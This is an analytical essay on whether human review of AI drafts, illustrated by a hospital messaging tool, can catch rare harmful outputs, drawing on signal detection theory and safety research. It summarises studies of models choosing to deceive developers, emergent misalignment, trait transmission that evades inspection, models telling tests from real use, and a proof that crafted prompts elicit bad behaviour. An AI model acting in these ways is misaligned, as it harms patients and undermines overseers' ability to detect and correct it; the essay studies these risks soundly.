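# Is human-in-the-loop monitoring an adequate safeguard against rare harmful AI outputs in high-stakes work?

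## What is the claim, and what would count as an adequate safeguard?

In human-in-the-loop monitoring, a person must approve or change an AI system's output, such as a letter, a diagnosis or a piece of code, before it takes effect. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on AI in policing, describes human review as the most commonly proposed safety measure for AI in high-stakes work. AI companies also require it of their customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid customers to automate high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as medicine, housing, employment and credit. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person with authority to change high-risk advice to review it before it reaches anyone who might rely on it. Where the law allows, Anthropic waives this requirement for some decisions wholly in the individual's favour, such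 as paying an insurance claim.

A common argument for such rules is that nobody can guarantee a model is free of biased or harmful outputs, because AI models learn from flawed data, and that the only known remedy is for a person to monitor those outputs.

### Language models and their outputs

A language model is a program that continues text. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes it as a complex machine for calculating probabilities. Given a prompt, the model calculates how likely each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) is to come next, picks one of the likelier ones, and repeats until the answer is complete.

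The probabilities come from training. An algorithm has the model predict an enormous body of text, much of it from the open internet, and adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections when its predictions are wrong. Developers then train it further on smaller datasets and on people's ratings of its answers, which steers it towards text that people find acceptable. This basic procedure does not check whether a given sentence is true or safe.

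An output is whatever the model delivers at the end, such as a reply, a summary or a ranking of job applicants. Some models work as agents, which pursue a goal using tools like a web browser, and their outputs include actions like sending an email or deleting a file. A harmful output is one that would injure, wrong or unfairly disadvantage someone if acted on. For example, a polite, fluent message that gives the wrong drug dose is a harmful output. Offensive text that is discarded immediately doesn't count as harm done.

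### In the loop and on the loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, it meant a user who must prevent unintended harm; in the debate over autonomous weapons, someone who must authorise a consequential action; and in machine learning, someone whose labels and corrections help train the model. One person clicking "approve" may have all three roles at once, so it is easy to assume the click achieves more than it does. A doctor who approves a message without noticing that it gives the wrong dose has authorised it and can be held responsible, but the patient is no safer. The claim examined here is about preventing harm.

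A human *on* the loop is different from a human in the loop. The European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) listed both as ways to secure oversight, and writers have used the terms loosely since. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the clearest test, which is what happens when the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, no output takes effect without that person's contribution. With a human on the loop, the system runs by default, and the person can stop or change it. Baum and Laux place the border between levels five and six of an older scale of automation. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out.

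By this test, a reviewer who approves everything unread is still in the loop, because their sign-off is mandatory. Baum and Laux therefore distinguish a reviewer's position in the process from the effectiveness of their oversight. To oversee a system effectively, the reviewer also needs ability, information and authority. The EU's AI Act requires effective oversight for high-risk systems.

### A hospital with 100,000 drafts a year

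In a hypothetical hospital, a language model drafts 100,000 replies a year to patients' messages, and a clinician must approve, edit or discard each one before it is sent. Real hospitals use similar systems. WashU IT, Washington University's computing department, describes one that the university's medical school shares with BJC HealthCare, whose clinicians receive more than 5 million patient messages a year. A tool from Epic, a maker of medical-records software, reads the incoming message and relevant parts of the patient's record and drafts a reply, but never sends it.

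The appeal is easy to see, since the number of messages written by patients rose 153% between 2020 and 2025 (Olsen, 2026, *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*). The figure of 100,000 is also realistic. The tool was at one point producing a million drafts a month across 150 health systems and medical groups, an average of about 80,000 a year for each, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic touts new AI applications to streamline charting*.

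Four quantities describe how well the clinicians' check works. Prevalence is the share of drafts that are harmful. The catch rate is the share of harmful drafts that the check stops. A false alarm is a harmless draft that the check stops or flags. Residual harm is what still gets through:

residual harm = number of outputs × prevalence × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose, for illustration, that one draft in 1,000 is harmful and that clinicians catch 80% of those. If the model writes 100,000 drafts a year, 100 are harmful and 20 of those reach patients. If clinicians also hold up 2% of the harmless drafts, they deal with about 2,000 false alarms to stop 80 harmful drafts. The formula leaves out the harm that a reviewer adds by editing a good draft into a bad one.

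The number of edits doesn't measure what share of harmful outputs reviewers catch. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and finds that in live pilots, clinicians had to edit nearly every draft before sending it. The drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies, so an edit may only shorten the text.

### The claim in four steps

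Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The data from which AI models learn contain biased and harmful material.
2. So nobody can guarantee that a model will never produce a harmful output.
3. A person who checks the outputs before they take effect will stop the harmful ones that remain.
4. Nobody knows of any other remedy.

It is quite possible to accept that no model comes with a guarantee and still doubt that reviewers catch what slips through.

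In October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3, then the largest publicly disclosed language model of its type. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises the meeting. One participant noted that all datasets are biased in some ways, and concluded that the task is to address harmful biases, since eliminating all bias is impossible. The group discussed nine possible remedies, including changing the training data, filtering outputs with a second model, and testing for bias before release, and considered none of them a complete solution. One participant then argued that keeping a human in the loop of text generation is critical.

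That is the opinion of one unnamed person (the meeting's rules kept speakers anonymous), and the summary records no evidence for it, so it is weak support for such a widespread rule. The same discussion also counts against the fourth step as it stands, because participants considered nine other remedies, all imperfect. Some favoured a further option, avoiding certain uses altogether.

In June 2022 the language model developers Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs published a *Joint Recommendation for Language Model Deployment*. It advised developers to minimise sources of bias in training data and to document known weaknesses, because prevention cannot always eliminate the potential for unintended harm. This advice is close to the first two steps, but the companies did not go on to call for a human in the loop.

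The CSET primer by Ji and colleagues followed in December 2023. It reviewed four families of control: editing the training data, further training on chosen examples, training on feedback from people or from another model, and filtering prompts and outputs. They concluded that even the most advanced controls cannot guarantee that a model will never produce an undesirable output, but added that success may be a matter of how often it does. The frequency matters for the hospital because "no guarantee" is true both of a model that errs once in a hundred drafts and of one that errs once in ten million, which would produce one harmful draft a century there.

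*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) comes close to making the full claim when it opens by saying that high-risk uses of AI present "problems that may only be ameliorated by human oversight". It then concedes that the field has no common understanding of what human oversight is, and that practitioners struggle to design and evaluate it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the broadest expert assessment, is more guarded. It drew on more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations. It describes human oversight as essential in some safety-critical applications, and important where wrong decisions can do significant harm, as in finance, healthcare and policing. But it also describes a human in the loop as "often impractical", because some decisions happen too fast or in chat applications with millions of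 users. Human bias and error can compound the machine's, and people tend to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or their own judgement, which is called automation bias. The report's summary table lists human review as one of 17 safeguards, which conflicts with the idea that it is the only one.

The problem of volume is worse for agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that as agents carry out longer chains of actions, people cannot approve each one. It proposes combining approval at set points, live monitoring, batch review and help from AI.

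The objection about speed does not apply to the hospital, since a reply to a patient can usually wait an hour, but the objections about human error and automation bias still do. That makes the hospital a fair test of review, because a failure there could not be blamed on haste.

### The best case for a human reviewer

The case for the claim is stronger than its history suggests, partly because whether a sentence does harm often depends on facts outside it. Suppose a patient asks about back pain and the draft suggests ibuprofen, which is ordinary advice. But the clinician learned in a phone call yesterday that the patient's kidneys are failing, which makes ibuprofen dangerous, and nobody has entered the call in the record. The clinician can catch this error, which a filter that reads only the draft and the record would miss.

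People can also recognise a harm that nobody anticipated. Participants in the GPT-3 workshop observed that no one can list in advance all the behaviours of a model that accepts arbitrary inputs. Bengio and colleagues note that developers need examples of a type of failure to train a model to resist it, and the filters that Ji and colleagues describe learn from examples that people have labelled. A clinician may recognise bad advice immediately, even without having seen that kind before.

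In Baum and Laux's terms, the reviewer is also a gate and can stop a message because of a doubt alone, whereas someone who discovers the error a week later can only apologise and repair the damage.

All of this shows what a reviewer *can* do, assuming they form an independent judgement. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* challenges that assumption. It argues that with a narrow tool, the human only has to decide whether the result makes sense in the wider situation. A general-purpose model takes over the analysis itself, so checking it properly takes the time and attention that the tool was supposed to free. The paper calls the hope of having both proper checking and the freed time "incoherent".

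That is too strong for the hospital, since reading a reply usually takes less time than composing one. But the time saved is small. Fierce Healthcare reports that Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, put it at about half a minute per message. Over 100,000 messages a year, that comes to some 830 hours, all of which is lost if clinicians spend an extra 30 seconds rereading the record for each draft. The scoping review found that measured time savings were inconsistent even in the pilots. A hospital that buys the tool to save time therefore has a reason to want quick approvals, which are the least likely to draw on the context that makes the clinician valuable.

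### Three standards of adequacy

Whether a safeguard is adequate depends on what it is compared with. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) propose two comparisons. Human oversight may count as successful if the person and the AI together perform better than the AI alone, or if they perform no worse than the person would unaided. Applied to harmful outputs, the first standard requires the pair to make fewer harmful errors than the AI alone. The second requires patients to be at least as safe as they were before the hospital started using the AI.

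Both standards are relative, and a hospital can meet both while hurting more people than it should. A third standard is absolute and requires residual harm to stay under a limit that the hospital sets in advance. A system can meet one of the three standards and fail another, as these invented figures show. They are harmful replies per 100,000 at a hospital whose clinicians would send 60 without AI and whose limit is 10.

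| Model | Model alone | Model and clinician | Better than the model alone? | No worse than the unaided clinician? | Under the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 500 | 200 | Yes | No | No |
| Good | 100 | 40 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Very good | 5 | 8 | No | Yes | Yes |

With the poor model, clinicians stop 300 harmful replies, but the hospital is still worse off than without AI. With the very good model, clinicians spoil good drafts more often than they fix bad ones, yet patients are far safer than they were without AI. Schlicker and colleagues' own experiment, with 48 physicians, also produced failures of both relative standards.

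The claim is that a person will stop the harmful outputs that remain, so it should be judged by the third standard. The first is too weak, since a reviewer who stops one harmful output in a hundred and adds none would pass it. The second is the fair standard for deciding whether to adopt a model, since patients' messages need answers either way and tired clinicians make mistakes too. To apply it, the hospital has to measure how often its clinicians err without the model before it introduces the drafts. The limit also has to reflect how serious the errors are. A hospital that would tolerate ten replies that send a patient to the wrong clinic should set a limit much closer to zero for replies that double a dose of blood thinner.

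## Why can no model be guaranteed free of biased or harmful outputs?

AI models learn from biased and harmful data, and nobody can guarantee that their outputs will be free of bias or harm. Both points are in the first two steps of the claim, but it is misleading to present the second as a consequence of the first. A model trained only on flawless data would come with no guarantee either.

### Patterns from the data

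Training adjusts a model until it predicts its data well, so the model learns prejudices and insults in the data the same way it learns other patterns. Ji and colleagues give the example of an image model whose training pictures of doctors all show men. When a user asks for a picture of a doctor, the model will consistently produce a man.

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, measured how readily language models reproduce toxic language. They took 100,000 sentences from English web pages, split each in half, and had five models complete each opening 25 times. They scored the results with Perspective API, a commercial program that estimates whether a comment is rude or disrespectful. Even when the openings were harmless, GPT-3 produced at least one toxic completion for half of them, and the smaller GPT-2 did so for 48%.

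A further experiment links this to the training data. Training GPT-2 further on non-toxic web pages lowered the figure from 48% to 23%, while training it on toxic pages raised it to 77%. Banning a list of slurs and swearwords only lowered it from 48% to 43%, since a sentence can be vile without them.

Those models had learned only to continue text. Since then, advances in the further training that steers models towards acceptable answers have made harmful outputs much less likely, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). But a prompt that gets a safe answer nearly every time can still get a harmful one once in, say, 10,000 tries. So the figures from 2020 support the first step of the claim, but they don't show how often a current model produces biased or harmful outputs.

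### What filtering achieves

If the training data are at fault, one natural remedy is to filter them, which works well against specific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a keyword list, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. They then trained models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the connection strengths that training adjusts).

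The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of the unwanted knowledge, and their general knowledge did not suffer. The missing knowledge was also hard to add later. Earlier safeguards generally failed after a few hundred steps of retraining meant to defeat them, but these models resisted 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about the unwanted subject.

The protection ended when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt; the filtered models then did well. This matters for the hospital because its drafting tool reads the patient's record every time. If the record still lists a drug that the patient stopped taking last month, cleaning the training data will not keep that mistake out of the draft.

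O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering works against general tendencies, such as rudeness or a readiness to help with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues both found that filtering toxic text out of training data sometimes made models easier to trick. They suspect that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

Many harmful replies to patients would fall into neither category. For example, a model that suggests ibuprofen to someone with failing kidneys is applying correct and useful knowledge to the wrong patient. Filtering out everything about ibuprofen would make the tool much less helpful.

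In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether filtering training text could reduce a model's tendency to misbehave. They suspected that models misbehave partly because the web is full of stories about AI misbehaving, so they trained models with and without text about AI. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers. Filtering cut the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 31% on one set of questions and from 40% to 22% on another. Adding invented documents about AI systems that behave well, which made up only about 1% of the training text, brought the 45% down to 9%. Most of that advantage survived later safety training, after which the model with the added documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time and the ordinary model 34%.

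Taking out the bad examples eliminated fewer than half of the bad choices on either set. The percentages are not rates of harm in real use, since a model that picked at random would score 50%.

Filters can also introduce bias. Ji and colleagues cite research in which keyword filters removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities. Gehman and colleagues note that toxicity detectors similarly overrate the toxicity of sentences such as "I'm a gay man". A model trained on less text about some groups of patients may well write worse replies to them.

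### Harm from data that look clean

Filtering presupposes that someone, or some program, can recognise the bad data. Sometimes there is nothing to recognise.

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher's traits can pass to the student through text unrelated to those traits, an effect called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reproduced this result with openly available models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They tell a teacher to love a certain animal or politician, then have it continue lists of random numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything but properly formatted numbers. The researchers then train a student, which starts as a copy of the same underlying model, on 10,000 of the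 remaining lists and ask it for its favourite animal or politician.

In one case, a student model whose teacher was instructed to love Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student whose teacher had no such instruction. Inspecting the teacher's lists would have helped little. In the animal version, a classifier for distinguishing a trait-carrying teacher's lists from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.50 is chance.

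Researchers disagree about how widely this effect occurs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged. The effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student named wolves in about 50% of its answers when the test opened with the same instruction as the training, and in 13% when there was no instruction. But *The Balloon Effect* (2026) reports that traits do pass to students when training can change every parameter, even after researchers alter the data to block them. It measures the probability that a student assigns to each animal, not just the answer the student gives, so it may detect effects too small for Nief and colleagues' test.

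Some models seem barely susceptible, and van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in one of the three models they tested. These experiments show that the channel exists, but they leave open whether it transmits anything dangerous to a commercial medical model.

Emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad data in one narrow area causes bad behaviour in others, is easier to connect with harm. Betley and colleagues showed it with insecure computer code, among other things. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), further training on risky financial data raised the rate of misaligned answers in Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model, from 0% to 40.7%. Screening that dataset for medical errors would have found none. The damage also varies from question to question, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*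 (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), so a short test can easily miss it.

### Errors from flawless data

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model would still make things up even if its training data contained no false or harmful statements.

Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as their main example. No pattern connects a name to a date, so a model can learn only the birthdays in its training data. Asked about anyone else, a model that has learned what text about birthdays looks like will still tend to produce a date, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. They prove that after the first stage of training, the error rate on such facts should be at least about the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong.

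The number of facts that appear only once in the data indicates how many others the data missed. Similarly, a birdwatcher who keeps recording species for the first time probably has many left to find. The proof also assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match real frequencies, which the first stage of training encourages.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average. They propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses nine, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess has more than a 90% chance of being right.

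They also argue that such errors are not inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, and responds "I don't know" to everything else, never makes anything up. The hospital could have that guarantee if it accepted a tool that answered only a few simple questions, such as its opening hours.

### An unlikely behaviour can still be prompted

A language model normally gives every possible string of text some probability, however tiny (Kalai and Vempala, 2023, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*), so every harmful string has some chance of appearing. This is hardly alarming, because many systems skip the least likely words when they choose the next one, and a reply with a chance of one in a trillion trillion will almost certainly never appear.

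Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove the stronger result that the right prompt can make an unlikely behaviour likely.

1. Describe the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊. The bad part has a small weight α, so that P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.
2. A prompt changes the weights. After a prompt *s*, the odds that the model continues like the bad part are α/(1 − α) × P₋(*s*)/P₊(*s*). A text that the bad part would write and the good part would not therefore shifts the model towards the bad part.
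3. Assume that the two parts stay distinguishable, so that each further sentence in the bad part's style typically multiplies those odds by at least e^β, where β is some fixed positive number.
4. After *n* sentences the odds have grown by a factor of e^(βn). Since α is fixed, a long enough prompt overcomes it, however small it is.

The length that suffices, in sentences, is

n = (1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

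where ε is how close the model's average behaviour must come to the bad part's, on a scale from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). For the Llama family of models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that β lies between 5 and 20. Take β = 5, ε = 0.1 and a bad part with a weight of one in a million. The formula gives 3.5 sentences. If the developer makes the bad part a thousand times rarer, it gives 4.9. Having the model write 100 answers and keeping only the best-behaved one adds less than one sentence more.

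To test this, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 to behave disagreeably, then prompted the original model with sentences the copy had written. About three sentences were enough to make the original behave disagreeably too.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. The first step holds for every model, because any model can be written as a mixture of two parts. The third makes a much stronger assumption, that the bad part remains distinct however long the text runs. The theorem also requires the bad part to behave badly after every prompt. A hostile persona might meet both conditions, but an occasional dosing error probably does not, because the model may write sensible sentences before and after it.

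The theorem also does not show that such prompts occur by accident. They consist of text typical of the model's bad part, and a patient describing back pain doesn't write like that. The theorem does not apply to a behaviour that training has removed entirely (α = 0), and it covers only the model itself, with no limit on prompt length and no separate program that blocks bad outputs. It is best read as a warning about deliberate attacks and has no bearing on how often ordinary messages produce harmful replies.

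### What a proof could cover

Engineers can prove some things about software, such as that the hospital's messaging program never sends a draft without a recorded approval. Every term in that statement corresponds to something inside the program, such as a send command or a log entry, and the proof would cover every possible run, including those nobody thought to test.

Nothing inside the model corresponds to "harmful." Whether advice to take ibuprofen is harmful, for example, depends on the patient's kidneys. Researchers who measure harm on a large scale therefore use a stand-in, as Gehman and colleagues did with Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. When they judged 100 of GPT-2's outputs themselves, they agreed with Perspective API on 80%. A proof that no output exceeds a certain toxicity score would therefore cover only the score, which people would still disagree with one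 time in five.

The hospital could also guarantee that replies follow a narrower rule, such as never giving a dose above the listed maximum. That guarantee would be useful, but the ibuprofen reply could follow the rule and still injure the patient.

### Why testing cannot close the gap

Without a proof, the hospital can test the model and count failures. Suppose it checks *n* drafts and finds none harmful. If the true prevalence is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the highest plausible prevalence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that value is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

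| Clean tests in a row | Prevalence still possible | Harmful drafts a year still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

A hospital that checks 3,000 drafts and finds no harmful ones could still get as many as 100 harmful drafts a year. The true number may be far lower, because 3/n is an upper limit, not an estimate. The test in the last row requires three years' worth of the hospital's messages, and someone qualified has to judge each draft. At one minute per draft, that takes 5,000 hours, and the count may have to start again when the developer updates the model.

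The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A hospital that tests a model in summer learns little about how it will handle the questions patients ask in flu season. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast rare failures. They measure each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, because two prompts that have never failed may still differ greatly, with one failing once in a thousand tries and the other once in a million. They take the ten highest probabilities in the test and transform each one, p, into −log(−log p). Under fairly general conditions, these values should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm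 of the number of prompts. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest probability to expect among many more prompts.

Researchers tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result. Across a wider range of test sizes, 34% of the forecasts underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

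The method cannot account for kinds of input that are missing from the test set. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) shows that its forecast can then be far too low. In a trial with real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the chance of an offensive first word for all eleven language models. The paper also describes a way to train models so that their failures are easier to forecast, which cut the squared error at least fourteenfold in two small demonstrations.

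*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a quicker way to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt. The method steers a copy of the model towards harmful answers, samples from the copy, and corrects for how much more likely the copy made each answer. With 500 samples, it can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 samples from the original model would most likely contain no harmful answers.

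These techniques suit harms that a program can recognise. Jones and colleagues mostly looked for a specific sentence or a keyword, such as "bleach" in a recipe for chlorine gas. No keyword identifies a reply that is fine for most patients but wrong for a particular one, so qualified people still have to do the slow work of counting the hospital's most worrying errors.

### "Not guaranteed" does not mean "frequent"

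The second step of the claim is therefore true, and for more reasons than the first step gives. But it is a weak statement, because clinicians' advice can't be guaranteed free of bias or harm either, and a hospital that refused all advice without such a guarantee could not operate. The lack of a guarantee is a reason to want some further check wherever an error could do serious harm.

The hospital needs to know the prevalence of harmful drafts, because it determines what checking is like. Suppose a clinician reviews 50 drafts every working day. If one draft in 100 is harmful, they will see one every two working days. At one in 1,000, they will see about one a month. At one in 100,000, a rate a hospital would consider very good, they will see one about every nine years.

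## How often does a reviewer catch a harmful output that is rare?

At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the hospital's clinicians review 100 harmful drafts a year. If they catch 90% of these, the residual harm is 10 harmful replies a year, and if they catch 50%, it is 50. To stay under a limit of ten a year, they need to catch more than 90%.

Physicians did far worse in the most comparable experiment. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that when Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, the reviewing physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. At that rate, between 67 and 75 harmful replies would reach the hospital's patients each year.

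Even this may be too hopeful, because a catch rate measured when errors are frequent may not hold when they are rare. Experimenters usually plant errors fairly often, since otherwise they would wait months for a result. Part of the reason the rate may not hold is arithmetic, which applies even to a reviewer who never gets tired or bored.

### Signal detection theory

A catch rate depends on both how well a reviewer can tell harmful drafts from harmless ones and how readily they flag a draft as harmful. Signal detection theory measures the two separately.

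Suppose that the clinician feels some degree of suspicion about every draft. Harmful drafts tend to raise more suspicion than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap because some sound advice looks odd and some dangerous advice looks fine. In the standard version of the theory, suspicion in each group follows a bell curve, and the two curves have the same width.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the clinician is guessing. (In medicine, "sensitivity" usually means the catch rate itself.) The criterion, k, is the amount of suspicion at which the clinician stops a draft. If the curve for harmless drafts has its centre at zero, then

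catch rate = 1 − Φ(k − d′)

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(k)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A clinician who lowers the criterion catches more harmful drafts and also stops more harmless ones. Only a higher d′ improves one rate without worsening the other.

The best place for the criterion depends on prevalence and on costs. Stopping a draft makes sense when the harm it probably prevents outweighs the time it probably wastes. To apply this, take the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier a given amount of suspicion is for a harmful draft than for a harmless one. The clinician should stop a draft when that ratio is above

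β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where p is the prevalence and a miss is a harmful draft that the clinician lets through. Scurich, John and Burns (2022), in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, use the same formula to decide which airline passengers should get a quicker security check. With two bell curves of equal width, the best criterion is k = d′/2 + (ln β)/d′.

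Suppose a clinician has d′ = 2 and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If one draft in ten is harmful, β is 9/100, or 0.09, and the best criterion is −0.2. The clinician then catches about 99% of the harmful drafts but also holds up 58% of the harmless ones. If one draft in 1,000 is harmful, β is 999/100, or about 10, and the best criterion rises to 2.15. The same clinician then catches only 44% of the harmful drafts.

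| Prevalence | Harmful drafts per 100,000 | Best catch rate | False alarms | Harmful drafts that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 99% | 52,270 | 138 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 84% | 15,830 | 157 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 44% | 1,570 | 56 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 10% | 48 | 9 |

The clinician's skill and the weight given to each kind of mistake are the same in every row, but an alarm does less good when harm is rarer. Suppose harm fell from 1 in 100 drafts to 1 in 1,000 and the clinician kept the old criterion. They would catch about 40 more harmful drafts a year than with the criterion suited to the new rate, but they would also raise about 14,400 more false alarms. That is about 360 false alarms for each extra catch, when a catch is worth only 100 false alarms.

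The table also shows that a better model may do little for safety over part of its range. When the prevalence of harmful drafts falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, slightly more of them get through, because the clinician sensibly relaxes. The hospital mainly saves time, because it has far fewer false alarms to deal with.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. To catch 90% of harmful drafts at 1 in 1,000, this clinician would have to hold up about 24% of the harmless ones, or 23,600 a year, which makes sense only if a miss is about 1,750 times as bad as a false alarm. Holding up that many drafts is reasonable to catch a doubled dose of blood thinner, but absurd to catch a reply that gives the wrong clinic's phone number. A hospital that gives its clinicians one standard for every draft will therefore get too many alarms about trivial errors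 or too few about dangerous ones.

### How well reviewers can tell the difference

A d′ of 2 is already generous. Scurich and colleagues reproduce a list of published values for tests and forecasts. Most lie between 1 and 2, and values of 3 or more are rare. The value is 1.6 for experts reading cervical cancer tests, 1.0 for tornado forecasters, and 0.8 for eyewitnesses identifying a face.

Differences in d′ have large effects when harm is rare. With the same costs and a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a reviewer with d′ = 1 who follows the best policy catches only 4% of harmful drafts, while one with d′ = 3 catches 77%.

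There is little evidence on the d′ of people who check AI outputs. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.1.

The errors those experts noticed also had little effect on their final answers. They revised their ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error and in 17% of the cases without one. At the hospital, a clinician who has doubts about a harmful draft but sends it anyway has still failed to catch it.

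### Attention over time

The calculation so far assumes a reviewer who pays equal attention to every draft. During the Second World War, the British air force needed radar operators to spend hours watching a screen for rare signals, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a device to simulate the job. A pointer moved around a blank clock face in small steps, about one a second. At irregular intervals it jumped twice the usual distance, and the participant had to press a button. The sessions typically lasted two hours. Mackworth reported in 1948 that participants detected noticeably fewer of the double jumps after about half an hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

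Mackworth's result bears most directly on a human *on* the loop, who may have only a moment to notice that something is wrong. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, points out that a signal in a vigilance experiment disappears almost at once, whereas a medical image stays in view until the radiologist moves on. A drafted reply also stays in view, so a clinician whose attention lapses for a second can reread it. Mackworth's result alone therefore doesn't show that a person who approves each draft would miss the rare harmful one.

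### Searching for something that is seldom there

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested whether people miss rare targets even when they can look for as long as they like. Volunteers searched for tools in cluttered images of overlapping objects, similar to X-rays of suitcases. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did, an increase known as the low-prevalence effect.

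The volunteers also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare, as signal detection theory predicts for a stricter criterion. A stricter criterion is only part of the explanation, because people also give up sooner when they rarely find anything. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, had 141 students look for a rotated T among similar shapes. Students who searched longer before deciding there was no T did much better when Ts were rare (the correlation was 0.79).

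People also differ widely in how many rare targets they catch. Peltier and Becker cite an earlier experiment with 40 participants, in which three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. A hospital with an acceptable average catch rate could therefore employ some clinicians who miss almost every rare harmful output.

Fleck and Mitroff proposed that people see the rare target but press the "nothing there" button out of habit. In their experiment, the low-prevalence effect disappeared once participants could correct their last answer. If they were right, the hospital could solve much of the problem with an "undo" button. But Peltier and Becker report that they and other researchers failed to reproduce this result, and that Mitroff later published evidence of the low-prevalence effect.

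Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists at work, who have more at stake than a volunteer looking for tools. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists at one hospital, slowly enough that only about 1% of all the cases contained cancer. The radiologists, who had agreed to take part but did not recognise the inserted cases, missed 30% of the cancers. Nine months after the last reading, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed in the clinic.

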